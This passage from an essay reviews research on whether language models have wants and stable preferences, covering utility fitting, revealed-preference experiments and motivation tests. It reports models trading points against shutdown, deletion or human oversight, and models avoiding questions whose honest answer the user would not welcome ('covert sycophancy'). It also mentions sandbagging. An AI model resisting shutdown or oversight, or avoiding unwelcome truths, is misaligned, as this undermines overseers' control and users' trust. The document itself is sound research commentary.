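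Frankish also considers the rival idea that a chatbot wants to predict the next word. He allows that one could describe it this way, but the description would be nearly useless. To foresee its answers about Balzac, you would have to credit the model with detailed beliefs about which words follow which, whereas crediting it with a single belief about a wedding lets you foresee the gist of them all. So even Frankish, who thinks chatbots want almost nothing, doesn't think prediction is the best account of their aim.

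His appeal to needs is less convincing. He grants the chess program a desire although it has no needs, so a lack of needs can't be what rules a desire out. He must be relying on simplicity, the claim that a desire to play the game explains everything chatbots do. Refusals are a problem for this claim, since a refusal is not the most cooperative reply. Frankish could call refusal a special rule of the game that post-training added. But if every regularity in a chatbot's behaviour counts as another rule, "it wants to play the chat game" will fit whatever the chatbot does.

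Frankish also asks why we shouldn't suppose that people are only playing the chat game. He answers that what people say fits with everything else they do. Someone who says she is thirsty, for example, also walks to the tap. ChatGPT 3.5 only talked, whereas a coding agent edits files and runs programs. If we suppose that the agent wants the tests to pass, we can predict that it will try another repair when the first one fails. We can't predict this by supposing that it wants to play the chat game, at least not without many extra assumptions. By Frankish's standard, then, an agent has more wants than the chatbot he wrote about, even if it got them from its user.

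### Goals that last

A desire to play the chat game would be present in every conversation, which seems to conflict with the claim that a chatbot carries no goal from one conversation to the next. Whether it does depends largely on whether carrying a goal requires remembering it. Suppose a man has formed no new memories since a brain injury, and every morning a nurse offers him tea or coffee and he takes tea. Nearly everyone would say that he prefers tea, even though he doesn't remember choosing it the day before.

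If having a lasting goal means remembering it, the man has none, so wanting can't require one. If it only means having the same disposition the next day, he has one, but a chatbot might too, because its weights are the same in every conversation. Neither meaning makes it believable both that wanting requires a lasting goal and that chatbots lack one, and the sceptic's argument needs both claims to hold under the same meaning.

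A chatbot's tendency to refuse to help make a bomb is a disposition of this kind. Post-training put it into the weights, so it reappears in conversations that have no text in common. The tendency may still not be a want, since a thermostat's setting also lasts, but the chatbot's inability to remember earlier conversations doesn't rule it out.

A sceptic could reply that the man's preference responds to reasons, while a language model's weights are frozen. If the nurse tells him that the milk is off, he may ask for black coffee. The philosopher Grace Helton has defended a similar condition for belief, that you believe something only if you can change your mind when you get strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a chatbot can do this within a conversation, where it takes in corrections and learns from examples, although it keeps nothing afterwards. The weights hold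 its standing representations, and the activations hold the ones in use. The same answer works for wants, because a fixed disposition can lead to a different choice when the conversation supplies a reason for one.

A man can want a beer for ten minutes and then forget about it, so a goal that exists only within one conversation might still count as a want. When a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the request normally stays in the text that the network processes at each step, so it can keep affecting what the agent does.

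METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains the best-known measurements of how much work an agent can do toward one goal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it, and estimates the length at which each model would succeed half the time. A task has to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

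Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports their finding that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

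These figures measure how hard the tasks are, not how long the agents run, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figures also somewhat overstate what agents can do. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that agents manage far shorter tasks in real research work. But even a task of a few hours can involve many steps and setbacks, and an agent that gets through them has kept to its goal for longer than many human cravings last. This weakens the idea that a model's goals are too fleeting to count as wants, but not the literal claim that nothing passes from one session to the next.

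Some agents do carry goals between sessions, by writing them down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* discusses Smallville, a simulated town that researchers at Stanford and Google populated with such agents. Each has a short life story and a growing file of memories. A language model rates the memories for importance, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and plans the agent's next day. One agent's life story included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

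Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent has desires on dispositional, interpretationist and representationalist theories. Its behaviour tends to bring about the party and is hard to explain without mentioning the party. Its goal is also written in a file, as a sentence that has a clear meaning and directly affects what the agent does. Some philosophers think that people have an inner language of thought, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that English is the language of thought for these agents.

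This is a strong case, but it concerns the whole agent, including its files. The same language model could have played a resident who hated parties just as well. Suppose the man with no memory keeps a note by the kettle that says "buy tea", which helps him act on a preference he already has. If he bought whatever the note said, even after the nurse swapped it for one about coffee, we would begin to doubt that he cared about tea. The party planner might well plan a different event if its files were swapped in the same way.

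### Copied choices

If the argument from prediction fails, a sceptic can still argue that models learned from a vast record of human choices, so they may only be copying when they choose as people do. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy choices described in a prompt.

Researchers invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two had exactly the same value but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They reversed the names in half of the sessions. The models then stated their own preferences between a lottery, which paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances, and a guaranteed amount in one of the currencies. When the guaranteed amount was 10, so that copying people's preference lost no value, the models took it in the currency people liked but not in the other in 37.5%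 of the sessions. When it was 5, half the lottery's value, they did so in 17.0%.

In the next experiment, the people described in the prompt chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. This choice doesn't show which currency they like, since anyone would take the larger sum. The models still copied it about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o always wrote that it showed that people preferred Tenits.

The other experiments measured loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models could accept or reject each of a series of coin tosses, which would either win $6 or lose an amount that varied from toss to toss. Suppose a model will risk $4 but not $5. Dividing $6 by each of these amounts gives 1.5 and 1.2. The model's score is their average, 1.35, which means it weighs losses roughly 1.35 times as heavily as gains. A score of 1 means that it weighs them equally.

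Yechiam and Tarabeih first had the models read about a made-up experiment whose participants either avoided losses or took risks freely. Qwen averaged 1.74 after reading about the cautious participants and about 0.93 after reading about the risk-takers. GPT-4o moved in the same direction, from about 1.24 to 1.07. The stated number of participants, 43 or 10,583, made no detectable difference.

They then gave the models summaries of real research papers, all of which treated loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o scored 1.09 with no paper, 1.79 after the summary that reported the strongest loss aversion, and 1.04 after the one that reported almost none. Qwen's scores after the same two summaries differed much less, at 1.17 and 1.05. This experiment is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because the prompt told the models to use only the information provided, and a model that followed that instruction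 would have had little besides the summary to base its answers on.

The study supports the fallback, but less directly than its title suggests, because it shows models copying people described in the prompt, while the sceptic's claim is about people in the training data. Both models were also old by late 2026. At least with the currencies, the models copied less when copying became expensive, so they weren't copying blindly. A person with no stake in Tenits or Tanas might well copy other people too.

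Copying also doesn't stop a preference from being real. The man in the hospital may have started drinking tea because his parents did. We would have more reason to doubt his preference if he switched to coffee whenever the nurse mentioned that most people drink it. The mimicry study counts most against model preferences when read as evidence about stability, because a choice that follows whichever people the prompt describes is not a stable disposition, wherever it came from. Researchers could use the same design to test any preference they claim to find in a model, by telling it that most people choose the other option and checking whether its answer changes.

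A network that learned from human text would probably talk and choose in human-like ways whether or not it wanted anything, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that it does. This gives no reason to think that a chatbot wants nothing. The argument is also weaker for habits a model learned through reinforcement learning, which rewarded results rather than sounding like a person.

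## Preference as a pattern in choices

Researchers who test language models use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. A preference need not involve any feeling, and it is weaker than a want. A hospital patient with no appetite may pick soup over salad every day although he wants neither. Likewise, a chatbot that reliably chose a poem over a spreadsheet when offered both would prefer poems, even if it never did anything to get one.

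Some regular choices aren't preferences. If a woman always takes the left-hand lift out of habit, she would still go left after engineers swapped the two lifts, whereas if she preferred that lift, she would follow it to the right. Many language models have a similar habit called position bias, a tendency to pick the first (or second) option regardless of what it is. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, measured it in 20 models. In the worst case, Llama 3.3 70B, choosing between two equally attractive work tasks, took the first about 257 times as often as the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards the second. On average, models that reason in writing before they answer had much less of this bias.

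### Turning choices into scores

Researchers usually offer a model two options at a time and collect hundreds or thousands of such choices. They then fit a utility model, which gives every option a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a common choice, assumes that the probability of choosing option i over option j depends only on the difference between their scores, b_i and b_j:

P(i over j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)))

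Suppose that writing a poem scores 1, explaining a concept scores 0.5 and sorting a list scores 0. The formula then gives these probabilities:

- poem over explanation: 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62
- explanation over sorting: 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62
- poem over sorting: 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73

In practice, researchers start with the choices and use a computer to search for the scores that make those choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so 101, 100.5 and 100 would fit exactly as well as 1, 0.5 and 0. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the model dislikes a task or is indifferent to it.

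The fit is informative because it can fail. If the first two probabilities are both 0.62, the third must be 0.73. If the model instead chose the poem over sorting only half the time, no set of scores would match all three results.

Position bias enters the formula as a constant added to the difference. If the bias towards the first option is 1, the model picks the poem over the explanation 82% of the time when the poem comes first and only 38% when it comes second. Someone who tried only the second order would conclude that the model prefers explaining. Showing the model both orders lets the researcher separate the bias from the preference.

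A model might also choose the poem over the explanation, the explanation over sorting, and sorting over the poem. No scores can represent this intransitive cycle, because the poem would need a higher score than itself. Nobody could say which of the three tasks the model likes best. If it would pay a small fee to swap any task for one it prefers, a trader could exploit it by offering three swaps in turn, after which it would have paid three fees and be back with its original task.

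A few cycles are weak evidence that a model's preferences are disordered, because its choices are partly random. Choosing by coin toss produces cycles in 25% of triples. A model with perfectly ordered preferences and scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 would produce them in 21% of triples if it made each choice once. With scores of 6, 3 and 0, the figure drops below 0.5%. So one model can produce fewer cycles than another because its preferences are stronger, even if both models' preferences are equally well ordered.

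Some researchers use a Thurstonian model instead, which gives each option a bell curve of possible values with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)), where Φ converts the fraction into a probability. If two means are 1 apart, the option with the higher mean is chosen 84% of the time when both variances are 0.5, but only 69% of the time when both are 2. Giving each option its own variance makes it possible to represent a language model treating some options less consistently than others.

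### Parrots, property rights and lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted Thurstonian scores to the choices of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each model read two descriptions at a time and had to reply with only "A" or "B" to show which state of the world it would prefer. The replies are stated preferences, because choosing an event did not make it happen.

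They asked each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order. For each model they used about 9,000 pairs, 7% of those possible, and then checked whether the scores predicted the model's choices on pairs left out of the fit. The scores correctly predicted 92.0% of those choices for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a program that answered at random.

Accuracy rose with a model's result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.756), and cycles fell below 1% in the largest models. GPT-4o's scores changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, or put a long log of unrelated programming work before the question. When asked an open-ended question about which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the one with their highest score more than 60% of the time.

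This is good evidence that large models' answers follow a fairly stable order. Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that models have value systems of their own and don't just repeat biases in their training data. Coherence alone doesn't establish that. Most people would rank a great scientific discovery above a free coffee mug, and larger models can predict most people's views more accurately. If models answered every question by estimating the conventional view, their answers would also become more coherent with scale, and a utility model would fit them very well.

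"Utility Engineering" reports an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o choices involving different numbers of lives in different countries. From its choices, they calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked directly, the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

Mazeika and colleagues inferred that exchange rate from the model's choices; the model never stated it. They fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to the scores for N lives in each country, then calculated the rate from the curves. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a is 0.1 for both countries and b is 0.23 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same score as ten American ones, because 0.1 × ln(10) is 0.23. But with variances of 0.5, a gap of 0.23 means only that the model picks one Japanese life over one American life 59% of the time. A slight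 preference can therefore produce a shocking exchange rate if the model barely distinguishes one life from ten. Such weak sensitivity to the number of lives would also be strange, but it is different from a settled view that Americans are worth a tenth as much.

### Making models do what they choose

A model that only states a preference doesn't have to act on it. Wang and colleagues therefore had models name their choice on the first line and then carry it out. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest models of early 2026.

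The first experiment concerned tedium. A model chose between a shorter version of a task and a longer one that was always twice as much work. The three tedious tasks were converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms (NASA as "Never Actually Starts Anything"). For most tasks, the smallest choice was between 5 and 10 items and the largest was between 80 and 160.

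Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same length of output, which a desire to write less would not explain on its own. Wang and colleagues measured capability with a published index that combines many tests, and found that this gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second result could be chance (p = 0.10).

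In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues took 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, and added 20 artificial ones, which they called "leisure" questions. To make these, they first had models write essays on topics of their choice. Another AI model labelled 84% of the 400 essays contemplative, and the most common topics were memory and attention. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote questions that might have prompted such essays. For example, it turned an essay on fungi into a casually worded question about what makes fungi so special.

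Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, followed by requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. All 20 disliked recommending products and making ethical judgements. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which is a rescaling of Bradley-Terry scores. With a gap of 600, a model picks its favourite over its least favourite 97% of the time. The models ranked the categories similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.79.

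The term "leisure-seeking" overstates this result. Researchers built the questions to draw out the text that models produce when left alone, so the result may show little more than that models choose to write what they already tend to write. That is still a strong disposition to choose, but it doesn't show that the model regards anything as time off.

Wang and colleagues also studied which features of a question attracted or repelled models. They had the models label 514 questions on 15 features, then estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. Questions that a model could answer very helpfully gained 204 Elo points, and explicitly obscene ones lost 463. Questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome, such as whether a novel rejected by forty publishers is any good, lost 310. This means that such a question loses to an otherwise similar one about 86% of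 the time.

Wang and colleagues call this aversion "covert sycophancy". They think training has made the flattery of earlier chatbots less visible, so that models now avoid questions that call for honesty. The aversion appeared in all 20 models and is hard to dismiss, but the motive is less clear. Models disagreed moderately about which questions had which features, and Wang and colleagues accept that something else correlated with a label could be driving the choices. Telling someone an unwelcome truth often also means judging a stranger's life on little evidence, which a model might avoid out of caution rather than a wish to please.

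The penalty for questions with a high risk of causing harm was only 120 points, even though the systems were trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers had already removed questions that an AI model flagged as harmful, so the figure reflects the milder risks that were left.

The last experiment used tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional work. Models chose between tasks from nine sectors and began the one they picked. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. Retail and finance were also below average, while manufacturing and health care were near the middle. Agreement between models was weaker here, with a median correlation of 0.53. To save money, the researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

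Wang and colleagues compare their method to economics experiments in which people receive what they pick and so have a reason to choose honestly. The comparison is inexact because a person who chooses 160 temperature conversions will be bored by them, while it is an open question whether a model bears any burden at all. But the method does show what a model picks when the choice determines its next few thousand words, which we can't learn from a stated preference.

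### Do the choices fit together?

On the Quora questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles. The correlation between the capability index and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. Models had to carry out their choices in this test, and the result appears to confirm what Mazeika and colleagues found.

Position bias explains part of the trend. The scores correct for it, but Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices, and a model that keeps choosing the first option will often produce cycles. When they dropped the six most biased models, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On the work tasks, dropping the most biased models left a correlation of −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models.

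They consider the full results more representative, because a model that chooses in circles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging how far anyone can rely on a model's choices. But a model that always picks the first task listed may have no preference between the tasks, so removing this habit doesn't make its preferences more coherent. More capable models also had stronger preferences (a correlation of 0.51 on the Quora questions), and stronger preferences produce fewer cycles even if their order stays the same. The evidence that capable models choose more decisively is therefore better than the evidence that their preferences are better ordered.

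### Points against shutdown

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used a different kind of test and reached a much more sceptical conclusion. They told eight models to choose 1, 2 or 3 in a game, where each choice earned that many points, and to try to get as many points as possible. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty: a period of shutdown, a chance of deletion, less computing power, the loss of recent capabilities or a period of human oversight. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time.

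The penalty or reward ran from 0 (none) to 10 (most extreme). Each model played each version 550 times, 50 at each of the 11 levels. If a model cares about both shutdown and points, it should take the three points when the shutdown is short and give them up when it is long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something like this with deletion, taking the points when the risk was below 50% and refusing them at 50% or above. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points at any risk of deletion and ignored almost everything else.

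Mikaelson and colleagues examined 48 combinations of eight models and six versions. They found meaningful coherence in five (10.4%), a weak trade-off in 17, and no detectable trade-off in 26 (54.2%). They conclude that current models lack unified preference structures.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, the model's choices didn't change between level 0 and level 10. Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved this way in all six versions. A model that takes three points every time, after being told that its goal is to maximise points, is choosing coherently. It may be indifferent to oversight, or it may be following instructions.

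The "weak" group also contains some very large effects. When the threat was deletion, GPT-4o's rate of choosing its main option changed by 100 percentage points, but it didn't count as coherent because a model's choices had to move in one direction through all 11 levels without reversing. With 50 plays at each level, a model whose preferences shifted steadily could fail this test by chance. Mikaelson and colleagues admit that some of their cut-offs are arbitrary.

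They also tested whether models avoided shutdown only to keep earning points, by telling them it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost exactly as before, which counts against that explanation. GPT-5's aversion to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which they take as partial support for the explanation. But the estimated effect had barely changed, from −0.20 to −0.16, and they had collected only ten plays per level instead of 50, so the smaller sample could easily account for the loss of significance.

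Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't carry out their threats of shutdown or keep their promises of time off. By the standard of Wang and colleagues, these are therefore stated preferences.

### Whether the results conflict

"Coherence" means different things in the two studies. Wang and colleagues ask whether a model's choices among many tasks fit a single ranking. Mikaelson and colleagues ask whether a model trades one thing for another at a steady rate as the amount it must give up increases. A person may have the first kind of coherence without the second, such as a firm ranking of favourite composers but no idea how much they would pay to hear any of them. The points game also sets the supposed preference against an explicit instruction, while the task experiments leave the model free to choose.

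GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the test. In the study by Mazeika and colleagues, scores predicted 92% of its choices between states of the world. In the points game, its choices responded to the level of the penalty or reward in all six versions, but met the standard for coherence in only one. The two findings are compatible.

They do conflict with the more ambitious claim that a single system of values governs all of a capable model's choices. A model with such a system ought to weigh shutdown against points about as smoothly as it ranks one event above another. The task experiments support the more modest claim that models have fairly consistent dispositions within one kind of choice. Nobody has yet shown that these dispositions combine across kinds of choice into one set of priorities.

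### When models may say that it depends

Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both forced models to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much forcing a choice matters. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in the abstract, and then choose what to do in 3,000 written dilemmas where those values clash. They call the choices in the dilemmas revealed preferences, although the models only answered questions about imaginary situations. For each model, they ranked the values once from each set of choices and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

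When models had to pick a side in both parts, how well the two parts agreed varied greatly by model. Mahajan and colleagues then let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, and left those answers out of the ranking. Agreement rose sharply. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Forcing an answer had apparently mixed the model's firm priorities with many near-arbitrary picks.

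When the researchers allowed the same answers in the dilemmas too, agreement fell to around zero, and for some models below it. Many of those models answered "depends" or "equal" so often that few choices remained to rank, and the ranking became mostly noise, so the low agreement doesn't mean that they act against their values. The same model can appear to follow its values or act against them, depending on which answers the researchers allow.

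Forced choices may reveal existing preferences rather than create them. A guest who says he doesn't mind which cake he gets, but takes the chocolate one nine times out of ten, has a preference. Chatbots may also say "it depends" because post-training has taught them to be diplomatic about values. If a model treats two options as equal, it should choose each about 50% of the time once researchers have balanced the order. But in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o favoured one side by 90% to 10% on average. Forced choices are most misleading when researchers discard these percentages and keep only the winner, because a 52% lean then counts as much as a 98% one.

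### What developers have tested

Starting with Claude 4, Anthropic has reported tests of its models' task preferences in system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Given pairs of tasks, Claude Opus 4 most strongly avoided harmful ones, such as engineering a deadly virus. It less strongly preferred tasks that let it write freely, and weakly preferred easier tasks to harder ones. Its choices had no measurable connection with subject matter.

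One of the options was to opt out and do nothing, which Anthropic scored as zero. Ordinary utility scores show only that a model likes one task less than another, but a score below zero here means the model would rather do nothing than do the task.

According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos together cover five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. The cards cover only Claude models, and Anthropic both trained the models and chose the tests. Still, the aversion to harmful tasks is what post-training should produce. The same disposition probably leads the models to refuse when a user makes a harmful request and offers no alternative.

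### Preferences nobody aimed for

Other preferences are harder to trace to anything a developer intended. Wang and colleagues call many of their findings "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. A company that sells an assistant would presumably want it to be happy with tedious work, since much of what customers want done is tedious. Developers have trained many of these models intensively on coding, yet the models would rather answer contemplative questions than help someone fix a computer. Developers also seem to have had no reason to teach the models to dislike real estate.

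These are fair reasons to think that developers didn't aim for such preferences, but training can produce a preference that nobody aimed for. In the experiment, a computer could check the answers to all of the tedious tasks but none of the creative ones. A list of 160 conversions has twice as many places to go wrong as a list of 80, while a request for metaphors for ambition has no wrong answers. A model that learned through reinforcement learning to avoid errors might choose the shorter list for that reason alone. This would also be consistent with the gap growing as models become more capable, if the more capable models had more training of this kind.

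Human text is another possible source of these preferences. People often complain about tedious work, and a network trained on their complaints might avoid such work, or might produce an assistant character who does. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' scores become more alike as the models get larger, even across companies, and suspect that overlapping pre-training data is why. If so, the preferences are "emergent" only in the sense that the models learned them from the text.

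Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which preferences come from pre-training and which from developers' later choices, because they had no base models to test. Researchers could investigate this with open models such as Olmo 3 by offering the same pairs of tasks to every published version, from the base model onwards. The experiment would be awkward to run, since a base model may not carry out the task it names, and its position bias might hide any preference. But if the aversion to tedium were already in the base model, human text would be the likely source, whereas if it appeared only after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, avoiding errors would be the better explanation.

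## Whether models act on the preferences they report

A hospital patient with no appetite may prefer soup to salad but want neither. If he wanted soup, he would do something to get it, such as walk to the canteen. Researchers can test whether a language model wants the outcomes it ranks highly by telling it that an outcome depends on how well it does a task, then checking whether it performs better for the outcomes it prefers.

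According to most theories of desire, wanting plays some part in producing action, so a preference that passes this motivation test has a much better claim to be a desire. Failing the test is less decisive, because people want plenty of things they don't work for. A farmer who wants rain, for example, does nothing about it because nothing he does will bring it. But that explanation doesn't apply to a model that has just read that good work will bring the outcome about.

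### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences affect behavior in five leading models from two companies, which they don't name. They did the work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They chose 72 entities that a user might donate to. Each model said which entity it preferred in all 2,556 possible pairs, and separately ranked 36 of the entities in a single answer. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical orders.

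In separate conversations, Slama and colleagues asked models which of two entities the user should donate to. The advice followed the models' preferences almost perfectly (0.94 to 0.98). The match was nearly as close when models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 entities (0.80 to 0.91). The researchers had not told the models to act on their preferences, but they acknowledged in the question about pairs that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to do so.

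This matters to users, who could get slanted advice without knowing it, but it is weak evidence of a motive. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question when the choice is between good causes. A model with an opinion about which cause is better would give the same answer to both questions without being motivated to do anything for either cause.

The models often declined to give donation advice, so the researchers repeated each question up to 100 times until they got an answer. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they had ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). When both entities in a pair were ranked low, refusals rose by more than expected from the two separate effects.

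The reasons models gave for refusing changed too. Three of the models called donating a personal decision in 96% to 99% of their refusals about the best-liked quarter of entities. For the least-liked quarter, they did so in only 51% to 61% of refusals, and in another 27% to 30% they said they had to stay neutral.

Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish causes. The refusals could reflect reluctance to help a disliked cause, but controversy could also explain both the refusals and the low ranking. A divisive organisation might rank low and also trigger the caution about controversial subjects that models learn in post-training. The ranking would then have no influence of its own on the refusals.

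Their reading-comprehension experiment came closer to the motivation test. Models were told that the user was in a competition and that correct answers would let the user donate the winnings to a named entity. They then answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. On the larger of two question sets, two models were more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64, and two others showed no clear relationship. The fifth tended to be less accurate for entities it preferred, but this result met the researchers' significance threshold only on the smaller set.

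The correlations make these effects seem much bigger than they are. A rank correlation measures how reliably accuracy rises with preference, not how much it rises. In the model with the correlation of 0.64, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

Refusals on this task were just as mixed. One model refused more often when an entity it disliked would benefit, and in those cases it was also more likely to say that answering would be cheating. Another refused more often when the money would go to entities it liked, and two models never refused.

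Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks involving web searches and programming, including some hacking challenges. They found no difference between work that would benefit a model's five favourite entities and work that would benefit its five least favourite, but they had too few trials to detect a small one. They suggest that training models to be helpful may create such strong pressure to do well that preferences have little effect. Or the preferences may be associations learned from text, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to affect behaviour. They did not directly measure sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance that worries safety researchers, but a model whose preferences don't affect its work would have one less reason to do it.

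### Offering models what they prefer

An accuracy test can miss a motive if trying harder doesn't help. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, therefore used writing tasks on which models do produce better work when urged to: persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on what went wrong in a technical incident, and translations from Chinese. (Ackerman says that a forceful instruction to give its best effort did nothing for a model's scores on standard science, mathematics and coding tests.)

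One study tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. It fitted scores to each model's choices among possible outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people of some nationality or religion, saving animals, or passing a law. The scores predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, so by the usual standard these models had very orderly preferences.

Each model then wrote two versions of the same piece for a competition. In one prompt, a sponsor promised to fund an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking if the piece won, and in the other, an outcome from the bottom third. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, ranked saving 60 giant pandas near the top of the animal outcomes and saving one cockroach near the bottom. Three other AI models, which saw nothing about the sponsor, judged by majority vote which version was better.

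If the models were motivated by these outcomes, the pieces written for preferred ones should have won clearly more than half the time. They won 51.2%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Zhou and Ackerman ran several other comparisons in the same way:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Share won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
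| Preferred outcome | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 |
| Children's hospital, plus an instruction to try harder | Children's hospital only | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

The percentages leave out ties. In the main comparison, the judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 pairs, so the preferred outcomes made even less difference than 51.2% suggests.

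On its own, a result this close to 50% could mean that the judges can't tell good writing from bad, or that the models can't improve their work. The instruction to try harder produced reliably better work in 25 of the 28 combinations, which rules out both explanations. It also made incident reports about 66 words longer, whereas a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

What the sponsor would fund can affect the writing, even though the models' own rankings of outcomes didn't predict how. For the harmful outcomes, Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. After discarding outright refusals, they found that the remaining pieces were worse than those written with no outcome at stake.

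### Preferences inferred from decisions

A model might also act on preferences that it doesn't report accurately. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tried to infer such preferences from medical decisions made by DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 (*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, 2026). Each model estimated the probability that a patient was ill, and separately decided whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

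Suppose that a false alarm costs 1 unit, missing an illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. If the probability of illness is 0.3, the expected costs are:

- diagnose it: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7
- rule it out: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2
- defer: 0.5

A decision-maker with these costs would defer. If the probability were 0.6, diagnosing would be the best choice, with an expected cost of only 0.4. Yamin and colleagues worked backward from each model's decisions to find the costs that made those decisions most probable.

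The weights for different errors inferred from the models' decisions accounted for 61% to 82% of those decisions, depending on the model. When asked which weights they would use, the models gave answers that matched only 24% to 60% of decisions. All the models overstated how much worse it was to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm, compared with what their decisions implied.

The inferred costs had a built-in advantage because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the decisions. In some settings, models deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferring easily fits that pattern. When the researchers put a probability in the prompt, the models acted as though deferring had become more costly. Still, the study makes it plausible that a model can decide by fairly consistent weights and describe them badly, as people do when they say price doesn't matter to them but it affects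 what they buy.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' choices on standard tests with their behaviour in games. Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 took 15 tests, mostly from behavioural economics, that measure how someone weighs their own payoff against a partner's payoff, equality and the environment. The models then played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed.

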